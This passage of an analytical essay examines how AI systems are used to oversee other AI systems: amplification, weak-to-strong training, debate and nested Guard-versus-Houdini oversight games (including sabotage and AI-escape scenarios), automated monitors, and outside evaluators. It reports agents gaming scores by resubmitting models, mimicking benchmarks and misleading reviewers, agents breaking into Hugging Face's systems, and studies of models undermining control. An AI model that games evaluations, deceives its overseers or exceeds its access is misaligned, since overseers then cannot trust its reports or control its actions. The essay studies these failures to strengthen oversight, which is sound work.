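These experiments show that the process can be stable and efficient when a good way of splitting up the problem is known. They don't show whether people can split up real tasks, or whether a model could learn to split them up the way people do. The researchers also chose a set of questions that already included every smaller question the overseer would ask. They could compute the true answers, which let them measure success but made the tasks unlike the ones the method is meant for. In an OpenAI post about the experiments, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and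 expected later versions to include feedback from real people.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the induction in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. He first challenged the premise that trustworthy copies make a trustworthy team. He imagined good people each carrying out small steps of a computation that none of them understands. He argued that their goodness can't affect what the computation does, because none of them can tell whether it is doing good or harm. He compared them to the man in John Searle's thought experiment who produces Chinese sentences by following rules. The man can't use the system to order the food he likes, because he doesn't understand Chinese.

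Christiano replied that his argument doesn't assume that trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole. He thinks systems go wrong because some process in them optimises for the wrong thing. He hopes to start with weak models that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add ability without creating one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still set up a harmful process together. This position is better than the one Yudkowsky attacked, but it requires someone to establish at every round that no harmful process has appeared.

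Yudkowsky also doubted that every large task can be done as many small pieces of work. He imagined agents that each work for one day, begin with arithmetic, and can understand algebra by the evening. He asked whether any number of them could invent a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. Christiano thought they could do things that looked even harder, and proposed settling the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. The 2018 experiments couldn't do so because the researchers had picked tasks that they knew how to split up.

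Another objection comes closest to the worry about self-checking. Suppose a network chooses slightly better Go moves if it runs for longer. A developer trains a second network to immediately reach the state the first reaches after 100 steps, then runs the second for longer, and so on. If the original network would never have become really good however long it ran, this procedure only brings it to its limit sooner. The procedure has no outside check on whether the moves have improved. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for an unlimited time, but he thinks people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they face.

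Given that concession, the loop can make answers quicker to reach, as sharpening does, but it can't correct a mistake that $H$ would still make after thinking for as long as she liked.

Yudkowsky's last worry was that imitation is never exact. Suppose someone wants a program that solves a Rubik's cube. She can test whether it solves the cube, but it might also use the computer's memory to send phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest person wouldn't write such a program, and an imitation that was only a little less clever probably wouldn't either. But an imitation that people can't tell from the original could still have faults that people can't see.

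Christiano wants a smarter overseer to inspect the weaker model's internal workings, and separate methods to find the situations in which that model would behave worst, rather than relying on exact imitation. He accepts that both are hard. The overseer is itself supposed to come from amplification, so its inspection is a safeguard only if the earlier rounds worked.

Christiano also paid for objections. According to *Prize for probable problems*, the largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility means roughly that a system lets people correct it.

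### How errors build up

The exact induction works only if trust is certain to survive every round. If each round instead preserves trust with probability $q$, independently of the others, the probability that it survives $n$ rounds is $q^n$. For twenty rounds, that is 0.82 if $q$ is 0.99 and 0.36 if $q$ is 0.95. Both values of $q$ are illustrative, since nobody has measured $q$.

This result depends on the assumption that the rounds are independent. If every round instead depends on whether the same hidden weakness exists, all the rounds succeed or fail together, and the probability of success after twenty is still 0.99. But then no later round would reveal the weakness if it existed.

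Errors needn't accumulate for ever if later rounds correct some of them. Let $e_t$ be the share of wrong answers after $t$ rounds. Suppose that each round adds 0.01 and removes a fifth of the error already there:

$$e_{t+1}=0.8\,e_t+0.01.$$

The error settles where the two effects balance, at $0.01/0.2=0.05$. This works only if the checker doesn't share the errors it is meant to remove. If it shares half of the new errors in each round, those errors remain and the total keeps growing.

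| Rounds | No correction | A fifth removed each round | A fifth removed, but the checker shares half of the new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.049 | 0.125 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.275 |

These figures are illustrations too. In practice, errors could also grow faster than in the second column, because each answer depends on several earlier ones. In the card-shuffling task, an answer for 32 to 63 shuffles depends on two answers for about half as many shuffles, each of which depends on two more.

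### Small models as stand-ins for human supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a different part of the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023). They studied what happens when a strong model learns from a supervisor that is worse at the task and gets no help. They couldn't test people supervising superhuman models, so they used small language models to supervise large ones.

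They first trained a small model on true labels, then had it label new examples. They trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and trained another copy of the larger model on true labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{fully supervised accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

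If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the fully supervised model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest. The researchers tested them on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling. In reward modelling, a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, and developers then use its predictions to train the chatbot.

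| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% if the student was only slightly larger | A chain of intermediate models |
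| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, which is the most encouraging result. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence method raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method makes the student more likely to keep a confident answer that differs from the label, which helps if those answers are usually right. On some sets of questions, it made little difference or made results worse.

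The chain is the closest of these experiments to iterated amplification. A small model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which does the same for a still larger one, through two intermediate sizes. In chess, students had recovered less of the performance gap as the difference in size grew, so several short steps worked better than one long one. The chain helped only slightly in preliminary tests on language questions, and not at all in reward modelling. Its supervisors got no extra help at each step, unlike the teams in iterated amplification, so any gain had to come from how the larger models learned.

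The poor results for reward modelling matter most for oversight, since developers commonly use it to train chatbots on human preferences. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work badly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

Students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. When the researchers used true labels to stop training at the best moment, students recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap in reward modelling and 15 more on language questions. The researchers describe this as cheating, because a real supervisor wouldn't have those labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, though they had more capacity to copy them.

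Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiments may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they might learn to reproduce a human supervisor's answers, mistakes included, even when they could give better ones. The large models in the experiments had not been trained to imitate small models. Second, the large models' training data included text by people who could do the test tasks well, and may have included similar questions. Superhuman skills might be harder to bring out, because nobody has written down examples of them. As a partial check, the researchers used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise image models that had learned without labels. These models still did much better than AlexNet.

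### Later gains and failures

Later work has confirmed that the gain is real but fragile. *EnsemW2S* (2025) reports that combining several weak supervisors' predictions, one piece of text at a time, improved the student on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. The supervisors were trained only on examples at a human level of difficulty. As with averaging over teachers, combining supervisors would not remove a mistake they all share.

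*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the goal of the training. The weak model must be accurate on new cases and well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. The paper also warns against training the student for too long. In the large study of language models that Zeinalpour and Najafi cite, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) similarly found that too many teacher labels harmed even students with much more capacity than their teachers.

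### The gap recovered needs the true answers

All three accuracies in the formula for the gap recovered are measured against true labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nobody will have such labels for superhuman tasks that people can't evaluate. A researcher can use the formula to show that weak supervision worked in an experiment, but a supervisor who had to rely on weak supervision couldn't calculate it.

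She could measure how often the student agrees with her, but the same level of agreement can accompany very different results. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, she is right about 70% of them, and the student agrees with her on 80%. If the student disagrees with her only where she is wrong, it is right 90% of the time. If it disagrees with her only where she is right, it is right 50% of the time. If fully supervised accuracy is 95%, the gap recovered is 80% in the first case and −80% in the second.

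Burns and colleagues also used the true labels to choose their methods, checking results against them many times during development. They held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks to test the methods on cases they hadn't used. But no method worked best everywhere, so a developer with a new task and no true labels wouldn't know whether to reward confidence, build a chain of models or stop training early.

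In another experiment, the researchers trained a large model on weak labels, then used true labels to fit a simple formula to its internal activity. The formula was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% when the model had not been trained on weak labels first and 82% for ordinary training on true labels. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model, but the researchers still needed true labels to find them.

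A defender can reply that scientists often rely on tests done in other settings. If a method works on many tasks whose answers are known, that is some reason to expect it to work on a similar task whose answers aren't. This reply is fair and avoids circularity, because the evidence comes from labels that the student's supervisor didn't provide. Its strength depends on whether the new task is similar, and the differences that Burns and colleagues list are reasons to doubt that it is.

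They suggest looking for signs of success that don't require true labels, such as whether the student's answers are consistent with one another and whether it can disagree with a mistaken supervisor. They also ask whether anyone can reliably estimate a model's error without labels. Li and Cai's two indistinguishable situations show that, at least for the linear students they study, the questions and answers alone aren't always enough, so a further assumption or outside evidence is sometimes needed.

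### Withholding knowledge from the overseer

Researchers can come closer to the real problem by withholding answers they know from the overseer. Burns and colleagues compare their design to a proposal called sandwiching, in which people without expert knowledge supervise a model and experts mark the results afterwards. For example, someone who checks a medical answer with a model's help has to decide what to believe before a doctor says whether the answer was right.

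In another version, debate, two models defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and chooses between them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with judges who had no access to the source article that settles the question, so they had to rely on what the debaters said about it. More capable judges did better on most of the question sets, including one about long texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, judges' performance hardly changed with their capability.

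A successful test shows the researcher that the procedure was accurate on this occasion. It gives the overseer a reason to trust the procedure only if the researcher tells her the result and her next task resembles the test. Someone also has to know the correct answers, so these tests can't directly assess oversight of work that no expert can judge.

### Nested oversight

Engels and colleagues then calculated how oversight might work in several stages, where a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. They treat each stage as a game between a Guard and an opponent called Houdini, who tries to defeat the oversight. As in chess, players have Elo ratings. If the Guard's rating in the game is $G$ and Houdini's is $H$, the Guard wins with probability

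$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}.$$

A Guard rated 400 points lower than Houdini therefore wins one game in eleven. Each model also has a rating for general ability from a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. A model's rating as a Guard can differ from its rating as Houdini because it may be better at catching sabotage than at hiding it.

The whole process succeeds only if the Guard wins at every stage, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities of winning each stage. Adding a stage makes each contest more equal but also adds another chance to fail. The following table applies their formula to an illustrative case in which the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role.

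| Guard's advantage over an equally capable Houdini | 1 stage | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 200 points | 15% | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| 400 points | 36% | 49% | 50% | 47% |

Several stages help only if the game favours the Guard when it and its opponent are equally capable. Otherwise, Engels and colleagues find that a single stage is best.

They estimated the ratings by having language models play four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Debate, the judge is the Guard. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for sabotage in a program. In Wargames, it tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping in a story that a third model narrates. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they calculated these chances of success with the best number of stages:

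| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do by far the best, but its success rate is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win.

The games also differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, but more capable Houdinis hardly improved on weaker ones. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more because the more capable ones were more likely to write sabotage that worked, not because they hid it better.

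Engels and colleagues tested only single stages, not a whole sequence. They acknowledge that real stages may depend on one another, which could make errors larger or smaller. Their calculation also treats a defeated Houdini as a trusted Guard in the next stage, but losing a game of Mafia doesn't make a model trustworthy. The players were instructed to deceive, so their ratings may not predict how a model that acquired a tendency to deceive in training would play. These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for forecasting.

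### Formal limits on towers of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no finite tower of supervisors, each checking the one below, can give an unconditional guarantee. The argument starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

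Gumbau Mezquita considers a system that can carry out any computation and keep rewriting itself. He argues that a supervisor able to audit such a system fully would have to be just as general. The same problem then arises for the supervisor and for whatever supervises it. He also argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next changes itself.

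Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion depends on requiring a checking algorithm that never makes a mistake, settles every case and works for every system of this kind. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent someone from proving that one particular program is safe, or from designing programs so that such proofs are easy. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system at one moment, although the work may be too great to carry out. The theorem rules out the perfect version of the induction, but it doesn't establish how often a supervisor that accepts some risk would be wrong, and a tower that fails once in a million uses might still be worth having.

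*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), another single-author preprint, considers a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. Over an endless series of rounds, the chance of never accepting an unsafe change stays above zero only if the risks from each round add up to a finite sum. A constant risk of 1% has an infinite sum, and so does a risk of 1% divided by the round number. In the second case, though, the chance of having accepted no unsafe change would still be 0.87 after a million rounds, so the size of the sum so far can matter more in practice than whether the full sum is finite.

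Scrivens's more practical result is that when safe and unsafe changes look partly alike, a gate that learns to tell them apart must reject more safe ones to let fewer unsafe ones through. In one of his examples, the best possible gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes accepts about 9% of safe ones. If it accepts only one in a million unsafe changes, it accepts about 9 in 100,000 safe ones, so the system could make at most about 87 improvements over a million rounds. The result assumes that the overlap between safe and unsafe changes stays the same, so a gate that gained a better way to distinguish them could do better.

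A gate that requires a proof avoids this trade-off, since it can accept many safe changes without accepting any unsafe ones. In a simple case that Scrivens describes, a system is known to be safe by a margin $m$, and a change of size $r$ can alter its behaviour by at most $Lr$, so every change smaller than $m/L$ is safe. In a test on GPT-2, such a gate accepted 35% of the safe changes, though its guarantee relied on estimates of $L$. The proof also depends on someone having established the margin by other means. An engineer can measure a robot's distance to the nearest obstacle, but nobody knows how to measure the corresponding distance for advice about a transit system.

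## AI developers' use of models to check models

AI developers can't prove that most of what their models do is safe, and people have time to read only a little of it, so developers use models and other automated systems to check models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent could take it. The monitor checked more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000.

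A second system went through the agents' records afterwards. Each week it sent about 100,000 of them for further automated review, and people saw about 50.

The blocking rate doesn't measure how good the monitor is. Suppose the monitor blocks one action in 47,000 and never blocks a harmless one. If one action in 47,000 is harmful, it catches all the harmful actions, but if one in 4,700 is harmful, it misses nine out of ten. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to plant harmful actions and count how many get through.

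### A measure that Claude rates

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

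By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The evidence came from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic points out that its own models made the ratings.

Unlike Roxanne's notebook, the index can give an unwelcome result, as it did in February, when the figure was low. But that doesn't show that the ratings are accurate now. Suppose Claude mistakes 15% of AL3 work for AL4 work. If 5% of February's work was at AL3 and none was higher, the index would have read 0.75%. If 75% of August's work was at AL3 and 15% at AL4, it would have read about 26%. These shares are invented, but they fit both published figures, and they would mean that Claude led only 15% of the work in August. People could test for this error by rating a random sample of the same tasks themselves.

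The index also measures who did the work, not its quality. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Such work might well count as AI-led on Anthropic's scale.

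The authors' verdict was a real check because they knew the questions from their own research and could have accepted the papers. But it covers only two cases, and researchers may be hard on an approach that differs from their own.

### Agents that do alignment research

The same model has done much better on research where a fixed test decides what counts as success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct faults in small open models. They chose ten faults:

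- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, where a model complies with a harmful request in disguise
- prompt injection, where it obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
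- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it for all five agents to see. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. Most of their methods (74%) trained the faulty model partly on its own output.

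The score on each benchmark, or standard test, was the share of the distance to a perfect result that training had closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}.$$

This measure resembles the performance gap recovered, but with a perfect score as the upper limit. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each fault by taking their geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. A method that closed 0.6 of the distance on each of three benchmarks would score 0.6, while one that closed 0.9 on two and nothing on the third would score 0, even though the ordinary average is 0.6 in both cases. They disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

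The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. They didn't know that a further benchmark existed, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. On that hidden benchmark, the agents' top method improved on the original model for all ten faults. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Finally, Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one language model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and another grades the conversation. The trained models did better on almost every fault.

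The methods could easily have failed these tests, so their success is good evidence that they work on faults people already know how to measure. The evidence is weaker where a language model did the grading, as in Petri and some of the benchmarks, because a fault the grader fails to detect would not lower the score.

#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. These researchers produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

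Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people couldn't try again after seeing a result. They supplied about four ideas for each fault, whereas the agents' best method was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points too high. The result therefore shows that agents can search through many methods cheaply (about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher), but not that their ideas are better than people's.

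#### Claude as researcher and inspector

Agents trying to raise a score have a reason to cheat. Chen and colleagues flagged and excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it had written training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer of its proposal. Some cases involved more than one of these. One resubmission reached the top three for its fault by chance, but none of the flagged attempts became a reported method.

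The 2.4% includes only cheating that Claude identified. Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the monitor that approved each method's code, and the final judge of flagged cases. If it classifies some shortcut as legitimate, it could take that shortcut as researcher and approve it as monitor and judge. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

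Even when evaluators agree on which runs involved cheating, they still have to decide how to score them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. More runs of the same tests wouldn't settle which figure to use, because the choice depends on what counts as completing a task.

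#### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, which rates slightly higher on an index of general capability (158 versus 156). A developer would do something similar if it used each model to help align its successor. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data over about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the fully trained Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

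That is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for the Petri score itself, so the final score doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to a test that Sonnet 5 hadn't optimized for. In the main experiment, Petri could serve as a separate test because nobody had used it to choose a method.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

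When one model checks another's answers, the strength of its approval as evidence depends mainly on how often it approves wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a second model approves 90% of its right answers.

| Wrong answers the second model approves | Chance an approved answer is right | Chance a rejected answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 31% |
| 30% | 92% | 36% |
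| 60% | 86% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the second model approves most right answers and may be very capable, but its verdict is worthless because it has the same blind spots as the first model.

Accurate models often agree even when they have no shared blind spots. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right on 81% of questions. To measure shared blind spots, Shashwat Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), therefore measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy predicts. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy.

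They also found that in weak-to-strong training, student models improved more when their supervisors' knowledge differed from their own. A developer who picks a supervisor because it agrees with the student may therefore be picking the one that will improve the student least.

Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options and evenly spread mistakes, the rate expected by chance would be 33%. Some of the excess may come from tempting wrong options that would mislead unrelated models too, but shared errors, whatever their cause, make one model less useful for checking another. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from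 different companies.

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so the exact figures may have changed. If the trend has continued, oversight would suffer, because developers would be relying on model judges most heavily just as the judges' mistakes were becoming more alike. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect such checking to create false confidence "as correlated blind spots propagate". Their argument is an economic model, so its empirical support comes from measurements like those in the two studies.

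### When a second opinion passes for an observation

The design of an agent can hide where a claim came from. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe an agent whose tools include a "risk expert", which is just another language model. The agent sends it a task and gets back "high risk". The surrounding software records this answer as a tool result, as it would a database entry, and the agent bases its recommendation on it.

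Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering. It happens when a weakly supported claim passes through a trusted interface and comes out with strong support, though nobody has added an observation or applied a rule known to be valid. They argue that circular justification is inevitable in any system that meets three conditions:

1. It treats the agent's claims and the tools' outputs as the same kind of statement.
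2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the tool is.
3. It lets statements written by language models affect how much trust a claim receives.

In the loop their proof describes, the agent makes a claim, a second model generates a comment on it, and the system records that comment as an observation, which raises the claim's status. They say a better second model wouldn't change this, because it would still be producing opinions. They propose labeling tools by what they do. Observers, such as sensors and databases, provide data about the world. Computations, such as sorting a list, rearrange that data. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which the system should never count as observations.

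The labels are a good idea, since a user who sees only "tool result" can't tell whether it is an independent check or comes from the same source as the claim being checked. But Romanchuk and Bondar go too far when they conclude that one model's evaluation of another is unsound whenever the system treats both models' statements alike. Their proof shows that a model's opinion affects the status of a claim, but not that the opinion carries no information. In every row of the table but the last, the second model's approval raises the probability that an answer is right, and its rejection lowers it.

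A second model's approval can be informative even if it adds no new observation. The second model may have learned from documents that the first never saw, and its verdict can then convey information from them. Even if both learned from the same text, one may catch an error in the other's arithmetic. People rely on colleagues for both reasons, although a colleague's opinion isn't a new observation either.

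Romanchuk and Bondar would have the system mark every generator's output as weak. That is a safe default, but a developer can do better by testing the second model on questions with known answers and weighting its approval by its accuracy on them. The theorems about witnesses imply that the developer also has to test judges together before adding up their votes.

### What outside evaluators can add

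Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. METR's reviews under earlier arrangements show what an outsider can contribute.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had miscounted a staff survey in one of its risk reports by treating a missing answer as a "no". In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both corrections required a reviewer who could see the evidence and was free to disagree about it, but not a more capable model.

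#### An outside estimate of the speed-up

METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks, so the result didn't depend on Claude's opinion of its own contribution. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considered that share very uncertain.

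Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. The two figures needn't conflict. If AI made 55% of a project go 12 times as fast and left the other 45% (waiting for training runs, say) unchanged, the project would finish about twice as fast.

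METR's own estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also used Anthropic's benchmark index, which consists of tasks that are easy to mark and may exaggerate progress on other work.

Outsiders can't easily check the estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other companies to speed up.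 That concern is reasonable, but withholding the details leaves the public relying on METR's judgment, which itself relies on Anthropic's data.

#### Access and independence

The arrangements that followed the September pledges go further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team has six members, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't block what they publish. It can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but they may disclose the request and say whether they think it was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights, and those in the lowest of three tiers need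 the company's permission to publish.

METR takes no payment for this work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it free access to their models. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access might hesitate to offend it, so the right to publish its findings matters as much as taking no payment.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One is Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. OpenAI has limited what the team can see but has agreed that the team may explain those limits publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements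 but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge because the assessors don't get the same access as employees.

Evaluators who work inside an AI company can look for problems as they arise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a break-in in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trouble began long before outsiders had a finished model to test. Evaluators inside the company can also check whether its monitors cover every agent, which testing the model alone would not show.

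Human evaluators can't read every record. Suppose six people each read 50 randomly chosen agent records a day for a five-day week, 1,500 in all, and find nothing that the monitors missed. They could then be 95% confident that the monitors miss something in fewer than one record in 500, which still allows up to 2,000 missed cases per million records. Random reading is good for finding common failures, but evaluators looking for rare ones would do better to plant harmful actions in the records and see whether the monitors catch them.

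If outside evaluators have Claude do the reading for them, they are still independent of Anthropic, but they may repeat Claude's mistakes. A model from another company would be a better choice, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it would miss some of the same things. When the work is beyond any human expert, neither the evaluators nor Anthropic has the right answers.
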